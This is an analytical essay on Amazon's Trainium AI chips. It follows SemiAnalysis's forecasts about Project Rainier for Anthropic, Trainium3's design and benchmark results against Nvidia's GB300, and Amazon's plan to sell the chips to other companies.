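Patel and colleagues reported that Amazon was building a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, called Project Rainier. They believed one of the largest installations would be in northern Indiana, where Amazon had seven buildings with 65 megawatts of power for computing each, or 455 megawatts in total. Nine more buildings would bring the site to 1,040 megawatts.

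The number of chips is plausible for a site of this size. SemiAnalysis estimated that a 64-chip group draws 48 kilowatts, so 400,000 chips would need about 300 megawatts, plus some for the rest of the network. That would leave space for other equipment even in the first seven buildings. SemiAnalysis expected Amazon to install ordinary servers there and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the GB200.

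SemiAnalysis was cautious about what Anthropic could do with the cluster. It said Trainium2 was "not a proven" training chip and expected Amazon to use most of the chips for inference. It also claimed that 400,000 Trainium2 chips had less raw computing power than a cluster of 100,000 GB200s.

Whether this is true depends on what "GB200" means. SemiAnalysis later gave the GB200's speed as 2,500 trillion operations per second per GPU:

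| | Total 16-bit operations per second |
|---|---|
| 400,000 Trainium2 chips | 267 million trillion |
| 100,000 GB200 GPUs | 250 million trillion |
| 100,000 GB200 boards with two GPUs each | 500 million trillion |

SemiAnalysis didn't specify whether it was counting individual GPUs or boards with one CPU and two GPUs, which Nvidia also calls GB200. If it was counting GPUs, the claim is wrong, because the Trainium2 cluster would be about 7% faster. If it was counting boards, the claim is correct, and the Trainium2 cluster would have about half as much computing power.

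SemiAnalysis also objected that, regardless of this count, adding chips does not speed up the regular exchange of results that training requires. Suppose 100,000 chips spend ten seconds on arithmetic and one second exchanging results at each step. With 400,000 chips, the arithmetic takes 2.5 seconds, but if the exchange still takes one second, training becomes only about three times as fast. The links within a 64-chip group are also 25.6 times faster than EFA. SemiAnalysis thought Anthropic would need big advances in asynchronous training, where groups of chips don't have to wait for each other at every step.

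Amazon was also helping to fund Anthropic, its main customer for Trainium2. It had agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in the company, and it invested another $4 billion in November 2024. SemiAnalysis expected the new money to come back to Amazon as payment for Rainier. Anthropic's engineers still had to make the chip work, but its decision to use Trainium2 was not an ordinary purchase, because the supplier was also an investor in the company.

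### The September 2025 reversal

Nine months later, SemiAnalysis predicted an "AWS AI Resurgence". Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues said that investors were now exaggerating the cloud crisis. They did not claim that Trainium2 had caught up with Nvidia's hardware:

| | Trainium2 | GB200 | GB200's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, per chip | 667 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 3.75 times |
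| Memory bandwidth, per chip | 2.9 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.8 times |
| Memory bandwidth, per scale-up network | 186 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 3.1 times |

SemiAnalysis argued that Trainium2 offered more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's GB200 per dollar of total cost of ownership, but less training arithmetic. The table's figures imply that both claims hold only if a GB200 GPU costs roughly 2.8 to 3.75 times as much per hour as a Trainium2 chip. Trainium2 delivers more bandwidth per dollar when the ratio is above 2.8, and the GB200 delivers more arithmetic per dollar when it is below 3.75.

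If a GB200 cost 3.2 times as much as a Trainium2, for example, Trainium2 would deliver 16% more bandwidth and 15% less arithmetic per dollar. Nvidia could remove the bandwidth advantage by making the GB200 14% cheaper to own and run. Amazon would still benefit, because it would pay less for the Nvidia GPUs it buys.

Memory bandwidth matters to Anthropic because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This requires generating a huge amount of text. SemiAnalysis considered Anthropic the most aggressive AI lab in expanding this type of training.

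The argument is sound, but it has limits. No user is waiting for the answers during reinforcement learning, so Anthropic can process many attempts at once, which makes arithmetic speed matter more. Long attempts also create large KV caches, which make memory matter more. The best chip therefore depends on how long the attempts are and how many run together. Trainium2's cost advantage is also little evidence of how well it suits the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from existing text and arithmetic matters more.

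The reversal was also less complete than the headline suggested. SemiAnalysis had written in 2024 that Amazon was on a path to competitive chips, and in 2025 it still criticised EFA. The biggest change was in expected demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $5 billion during 2025, and SemiAnalysis could see three AWS campuses nearing completion, with more than 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic's training.

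### Anthropic's part in the design

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that Trainium2 was "converging toward an Anthropic custom-silicon program". They said Anthropic had been heavily involved in its design and now took part in every decision about Trainium. In effect, Anthropic was using Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designers, as its own chip supplier. They thought only Google DeepMind had a similar chance to design models and chips together.

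SemiAnalysis had some evidence for this. Trainium2's links can serve either the scale-up or the scale-out network, and SemiAnalysis thought Amazon and Anthropic had probably agreed on the balance in the 64-chip version. Patel and colleagues later explained that this version made up most of Amazon's production because Anthropic needed the larger scale-up network for inference. A customer that buys most of a product has influence over it. But SemiAnalysis inferred much of Anthropic's role in specific decisions, and the article gives no account from Amazon or Anthropic of who decided what.

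Amazon also kept control of the chip. It owned the design, paid for its development and could use the chip for other customers, which Anthropic could not do. Amazon uses Trainium2 for Bedrock, which sells companies access to AI models from several developers. According to Amazon (2026), Trainium2 handled most of Bedrock's inference, and more than 100,000 companies used the service. But this demand also depends heavily on Anthropic. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, estimated that at least 80% to 90% of Bedrock's customers used Anthropic's models.

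Amazon's chip programme depended more on Anthropic than Anthropic did on Amazon. In the September article, SemiAnalysis said that a large share of Anthropic's cloud spending went to Google, and that Google's TPUs handled most of Anthropic's inference. It expected Anthropic to buy many more TPUs in 2026 and to keep using Nvidia's GPUs. It also called Trainium2 "largely unproven" and reported problems assembling the systems. If Trainium became uncompetitive, Anthropic could move new work elsewhere, but Amazon would need another customer of similar size.

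### What came true

| SemiAnalysis's forecast | What Amazon later reported |
|---|---|
| December 2024: a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic | Nearly 500,000 in October 2025 |
| September 2025: just under a million Trainium2 chips on the largest campus | More than 500,000 in all of Project Rainier by February 2026 |
| September 2025: AWS growth above 20% by the end of 2025 | 20.2% in the third quarter and 24% in the fourth |

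Amazon announced at the end of October 2025 that Project Rainier was fully operational, less than a year after revealing it and despite a slow start. Patel and colleagues reported long delays in the first half of 2025 between the chips leaving the factory and Amazon receiving finished racks. They also said Marvell, Amazon's design partner, had taken far too long to develop the chip and had needed Alchip's help with its packaging.

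Sources differed on what the figure of one million chips counted. Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) reported that Rainier would have more than a million by the end of the year. Amazon's announcement said that Claude would run on more than a million Trainium2 chips by then, counting both training and inference, though a summary at the top of the same page said it already did. In February 2026, Amazon reported 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in total but still put Rainier at "500,000+". The total was large enough for Claude to be running on more than a million chips, but Amazon did not say how many Claude used. SemiAnalysis had given no date for its own forecast of nearly a million on one campus, so the February figure for Rainier does not prove it wrong.

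The growth forecast was more precise, and it came true. When SemiAnalysis published its article, the latest available figure for AWS revenue growth was 17.5%, for the second quarter of 2025 (Amazon, 2025). Growth rose to 20.2% in the third quarter (Amazon, 2025) and kept rising, reaching 39.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026).

It is harder to tell whether AWS grew faster for the reason SemiAnalysis gave. SemiAnalysis had expected the three campuses to push growth above 20%, but AWS passed that mark in a quarter that ended a month before Amazon announced Rainier's opening, though some of the chips may already have been earning money. The faster growth rate added about $740 million to quarterly revenue. Amazon called Trainium2 a multi-billion-dollar business that had grown 150% in a quarter. If that meant $3 billion a year, Trainium2 would have added $450 million to the quarter,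 a large part of the $740 million but not all of it.

Anthropic's use of Rainier also weakens the doubts SemiAnalysis had in 2024 about training. Amazon said the cluster provided more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its previous models, and in February 2026 it said Anthropic was training Claude there. Amazon did not say how efficiently the chips worked together or how much of the training was reinforcement learning, so its statements do not show whether Trainium2 was good at the kind of training that had most worried SemiAnalysis.

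Amazon also kept buying from Nvidia. In the results where it reported Rainier's launch, it announced new AWS servers with Nvidia's GB200 for customers training and running the largest models.

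## Amazon from late 2025 to December 2026: Trainium3 put to the test

Trainium2 worked for Anthropic largely because its engineers could write low-level code for the chip. With Trainium3, which AWS customers could rent from December 2025, Amazon also wanted to attract people without those skills. Patel and colleagues described the chip in detail that month, and SemiAnalysis ran its own tests in late 2026.

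### A bigger gain at 8 bits than at 16

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 96 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |
| 16-bit operations per second | 667 trillion | 667 trillion |
| 8-bit operations per second | About 1,300 trillion | About 2,500 trillion |
| Main scale-up networks | 16 or 64 chips in a torus | 64 or 144 chips with switches |

Amazon kept four stacks of HBM per chip but raised memory bandwidth by about 70% by replacing Samsung's memory with faster stacks from SK Hynix and Micron.

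Amazon made Trainium3 twice as fast as Trainium2 at 8-bit arithmetic within the same silicon area and power budget, partly by not speeding up 16-bit arithmetic. Patel and colleagues thought this suited Anthropic, which has the skill to train models in 8-bit formats. Most people who train models only know how to do it in 16-bit formats, and for them Trainium3's arithmetic is no faster than Trainium2's.

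Trainium3 also does 4-bit arithmetic no faster than 8-bit, whereas Nvidia's and AMD's newer GPUs do 4-bit arithmetic faster. This matters little during decode, because the chip can store parameters in 4 bits, read half as many bytes from memory and expand them to 8 bits before calculating. It matters more for training, because some leading labs already use Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, for part of their training, and Trainium3 has no arithmetic hardware for it.

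### Why Amazon replaced the torus

When the sub-networks, or experts, of a mixture-of-experts model sit on different chips, each chip has to send its tokens to the chips that hold the right experts and then collect the results. All the chips do this at the same time in every mixture-of-experts layer, and the destinations change from token to token.

In Trainium2's 64-chip torus, a message crosses about three links on average. Suppose each chip has six links of 100 GB per second each, or 600 GB per second in total. If every message uses three links, each chip can send only about 200 GB per second of its own data, because the rest of the capacity goes to forwarding other chips' messages. With an ideal switch, each message leaves the sender once and enters the receiver once, so each chip could use all 600 GB per second for its own data.

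The problem grows with the number of users. With few users, the messages are small enough for the torus to handle. As the batch grows, Patel and colleagues explained, the links suddenly fill up. Large batches also lower the cost of each token, so the torus limits a chip just when it should be most economical. Models without experts rarely need these exchanges, so for them switches mostly add cost.

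Amazon's first switches had too few ports to connect to every chip, so a message in the 64-chip system could need two hops within a rack and three to reach the second rack. Only 16 of each chip's 144 active data lanes lead to the other rack. Patel and colleagues suggested keeping the exchanges between experts inside one rack and using the links between racks for other traffic. Amazon planned to later install switches with twice as many ports, which would connect any two chips in the same rack of a 64-chip system in one hop.

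The 64-chip system is air-cooled, and the 144-chip system is liquid-cooled. Patel and colleagues thought 64 chips were enough for models with two to three trillion parameters, but that models above four trillion would benefit from the larger system. They expected most Trainium3 chips in 2026 to go into the smaller system, because far more data centres could house it.

### How Amazon keeps Trainium cheap

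Air cooling let Amazon use almost the same building design in Indiana as on a 2021 campus in Virginia, which avoided the delays of a redesign. Patel and colleagues considered this a sensible choice, though many in the industry see it as a sign that Amazon misunderstood AI. They argued that many liquid-cooled sites are poorly optimised and need chillers on the hottest days, which raises their peak power use from about 1.2 times what the computers draw to about 1.5 times. A site with a 100-megawatt supply could then run only 67 megawatts of computers instead of 83.

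Amazon also makes its suppliers compete. Marvell and Alchip both produced designs for Trainium3, and Alchip won. Amazon's Annapurna Labs itself buys the components for most of the chips, which leaves Alchip with less revenue. Amazon prepared a version of the network with Broadcom's switches in case Astera Labs, its main supplier, could not deliver enough.

Some suppliers give Amazon discounts in the form of warrants, which are rights to buy their shares at a fixed price. Amazon earns warrants from Astera Labs as it buys more of the company's switches and signal boosters. Each warrant lets Amazon buy a share for $20.34, so it is worth about $80 if the shares trade at $100. Patel and colleagues calculated that the warrants Amazon had earned by September 2025 amounted to a discount of roughly 23%. A similar deal with Credo, which makes cables, was worth more than Amazon had to spend to earn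 it. These discounts would shrink if the suppliers' shares fell, even if Trainium's hardware stayed the same.

### Software for everyone else

At launch, Trainium3's software presented each chip as at least four separate devices with no more than 36 GB of memory each. Anthropic's engineers liked this because it gave them close control over how data moves within the chip. But researchers testing small ideas had to split any model that needed more than 36 GB, even if it would fit on a single 80 GB H100. Patel and colleagues believed that researchers would not adopt Trainium widely until a whole chip appeared as one device, which Amazon planned for mid-2026. They said the work had been a low priority for Anthropic and Bedrock.

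Amazon also announced a new version of PyTorch for Trainium to replace the buggy route through its compiler. Amazon claimed that dense models (those without experts) trained this way could use 43% of the chip's 16-bit arithmetic capacity, compared with about 60% with handwritten kernels. An ordinary user would therefore get about 70% of the speed available to someone who can write such kernels.

In October 2026, after SemiAnalysis engineers had spent a couple of weeks with Trainium3 racks, Chen and Patel (2026) called the experience "great" in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*. PyTorch could now run each operation as the program reached it, as researchers expect, and in theory most code needed only its device name changed from "cuda" to "neuron". They thought Trainium's profiler, which shows how busy each part of the chip is, was much better than Nvidia's or AMD's. Amazon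 was using up to 80,000 processor cores to test the software automatically.

They ran into a couple of bugs, though, and judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". Two good weeks show that a capable team can now get started on Trainium without Anthropic's expertise. They are weak evidence about a training run that lasts months on tens of thousands of chips, or about its cost compared with a run on Nvidia's hardware.

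### Trainium3 against the GB300

In November 2026, Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results to AgentX, the inference test in InferenceX that replays real coding sessions. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the data came from 393 sessions shared by users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* explains that the system can serve most of that input from a cache, so performance on the test depends heavily on how well the system stores and moves earlier results.

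The model was GLM-5.2/5.3, an open model with 744 billion parameters from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in a 4-bit format. Both chips ran it with vLLM, a widely used inference program. SemiAnalysis estimated that a hyperscaler pays $1.05 an hour to own and run a Trainium3 chip and $2.31 for a GB300 GPU. Dividing those costs out of Faisal's figures gives the approximate output of each Trainium3 chip compared with one GB300 GPU:

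| Tokens per second per user | Trainium3's output per dollar, GB300 = 1 | Output per chip, GB300 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

Trainium3 did about the same amount of work as Nvidia's GB300 and cost less than half as much. In an earlier comparison of Nvidia's chips, SemiAnalysis put the GB300's cost at $0.12 per million tokens at 255 tokens per second per user. If that cost had not changed, Trainium3's would be about $0.05 at a similar speed.

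The equal output per chip is surprising because Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator, competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* put Trainium3's 8-bit speed at only about half that of Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300. SemiAnalysis partly credited Amazon's way of spreading experts across many chips. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) added that Trainium3, unlike Nvidia's GPUs, can reach its full memory bandwidth even when it moves data in small pieces.

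Nvidia's GB300 started answering sooner than Trainium3. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reported that 90% of requests produced their first token within 1.8 seconds on the GB300 and within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3. At 250 tokens per second, a 444-token reply takes another 1.8 seconds, so a request at those limits would take 3.6 seconds on the GB300 and 6.3 on Trainium3. A coding agent may make hundreds of requests in a row. Chen and colleagues still considered Trainium3 very competitive on total response time, but said the wait for the first token needed work.

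Chen and colleagues said that, at every speed, Trainium3 beat every accelerator on performance per TCO except Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. Faisal reported that in Nvidia's own results on the same dashboard, Vera Rubin produced 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. If that ratio and Trainium3's lead over the GB300 held at the same speed, Vera Rubin would be roughly seven times as economical as the GB300. That would be an enormous jump for one generation, which is a good reason to wait for independent runs. Even a much smaller gain over the GB300 would put Nvidia ahead of Trainium3.

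### How far to trust the result

Because the chips were about equally fast, nearly all of Trainium3's advantage comes from SemiAnalysis's cost estimate. Outsiders cannot check what Amazon pays for its own chip, but the estimate would have to be far too low to change which chip produces more per dollar. If Trainium3 cost $1.50 an hour, it would still produce 39% to 60% more per dollar at the four speeds. At 140 tokens per second, the two chips would produce the same amount per dollar only if Trainium3 cost $2.08 an hour, about twice the estimate.

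The comparison also uses the costs of a hyperscaler that owns the chips. An AWS customer pays Amazon's rental price, so Amazon decides how much of the saving to pass on. Nvidia could respond by cutting prices, but to match Trainium3 at 250 tokens per second, it would have to reduce the GB300's cost by about $1.30 an hour, or $45,000 per GPU over four years.

Amazon's help is a smaller concern. Its engineers submitted the AgentX results, taught SemiAnalysis about the chip and helped validate separate measurements of its components. But Nvidia and AMD had also tuned their chips for InferenceX, and they had a head start. By the time SemiAnalysis introduced AgentX in August, developers had proposed more than 70 improvements to vLLM and similar software for this kind of work. Still, SemiAnalysis labelled the Trainium3 results an "official preview" that might change, and they cover one family of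 models on one type of task.

A week later, SemiAnalysis concluded in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) that Amazon "has finally proven itself". The evidence supports this claim for inference against the GB300. For training, SemiAnalysis had published only a favourable first impression, not a comparable result.

### Trainium3SR and Trainium4

In December 2026 Amazon announced Trainium3SR to speed up responses. It combines Trainium3, which handles prefill, with a new chip that handles decode from SRAM (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Amazon said its own model, Ergo, generated 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the new chip.

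SRAM is much faster than HBM but holds far less, the same limitation that hurt Microsoft's Maia 100. According to Xie and colleagues, Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 GB at 4 bits each. If each chip had 1 GB of SRAM, a hypothetical figure, holding the model would take 550 chips. Such a system can be worth its price when users will pay extra for speed, but Amazon's peak figure does not show what a token costs. Trainium3SR was in limited preview when Amazon announced it. SemiAnalysis had told subscribers to its Accelerator Model about the chip in early October, two months before the public announcement.

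Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) reported that Amazon expects it to have ten times Trainium3's computing performance, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory capacity. A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had expected four times the bandwidth and the same doubling of capacity. If Amazon meets its targets, Trainium4 will have twice Trainium3's ratio of computing performance to memory bandwidth, so it will need about twice as many simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy. SemiAnalysis had liked the low ratio in Trainium2.

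### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced in October 2026 that the company would start selling its AI chips to other companies in 2027. Ehsan (2026), in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies*, noted that Amazon had left important terms open. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) put the start in late 2027 and reported that Jassy had called it a multibillion-dollar business. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon to Sell Trainium AI Chips Directly, Taking On Nvidia*, cited a Bloomberg report that Amazon will begin by selling complete systems and is already testing Trainium in data centres it did not build.

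Xie and colleagues traced the plan to December 2025, when Amazon moved Annapurna Labs out of AWS into a division that reports directly to Jassy. They thought Amazon had a strong case because its competitors charge large markups. But Amazon will want a profit too. If its price raised a buyer's cost from $1.05 to $1.60 an hour, Trainium3's best result would fall from 2.28 to 1.5 times the GB300's output per dollar. By late 2027, buyers will also be comparing Trainium3 with Vera Rubin.

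Air cooling should help Amazon sell to companies with older buildings. Software will be a bigger obstacle, since most buyers have neither Anthropic's kernel engineers nor Amazon's control over the rest of the data centre. Outside sales would spread Trainium's design costs over more chips and give more developers a reason to support it, but they would not directly reduce the number of GPUs AWS needs for its own customers.

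### What Amazon still needs from Nvidia

Even Trainium4 may contain Nvidia technology. Patel and colleagues reported that Amazon was developing two versions, one with UALink, an open standard for scale-up links, and another with Nvidia's NVLink. They expected the NVLink version to take longer and thought Amazon had negotiated a price that would give Nvidia well below its usual margin of about 75%. Nvidia had reason to agree, because a rival chip that uses NVLink keeps its owner dependent on Nvidia's systems.

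Amazon also chose Nvidia's NIXL software to move KV caches between machines. This lets a customer run prefill on an Nvidia GPU and decode on Trainium3, so each chip can do the work it does best. Customers can also add Trainium to an existing group of Nvidia GPUs more easily.

Some large customers want Nvidia's hardware anyway. OpenAI's cluster at AWS uses GB300s and Nvidia's network cards, and does not use Amazon's EFA network. EconoTimes also mentioned an August 2026 forecast of about $5 billion in GB300 deliveries to Amazon. At a hypothetical $60,000 per GPU, including its share of the rack, that would buy about 83,000 GPUs. If they match the GB200's 16-bit speed, they would have as much computing power as roughly 310,000 Trainium2 chips, over a fifth of the 1.4 million that Amazon reported in February.

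In December 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia would "stay King of the Jungle" as long as it kept accelerating its development, but warned that it could otherwise lose its lead as Intel had in CPUs. This forecast is hard to prove wrong, because any loss of the lead would suggest that Nvidia had slowed down. By November 2026, Chen and colleagues saw Trainium3 and Google's TPU "trading blows or even winning" against Nvidia's GB300 on cost, while Nvidia's Vera Rubin remained ahead of Trainium3.
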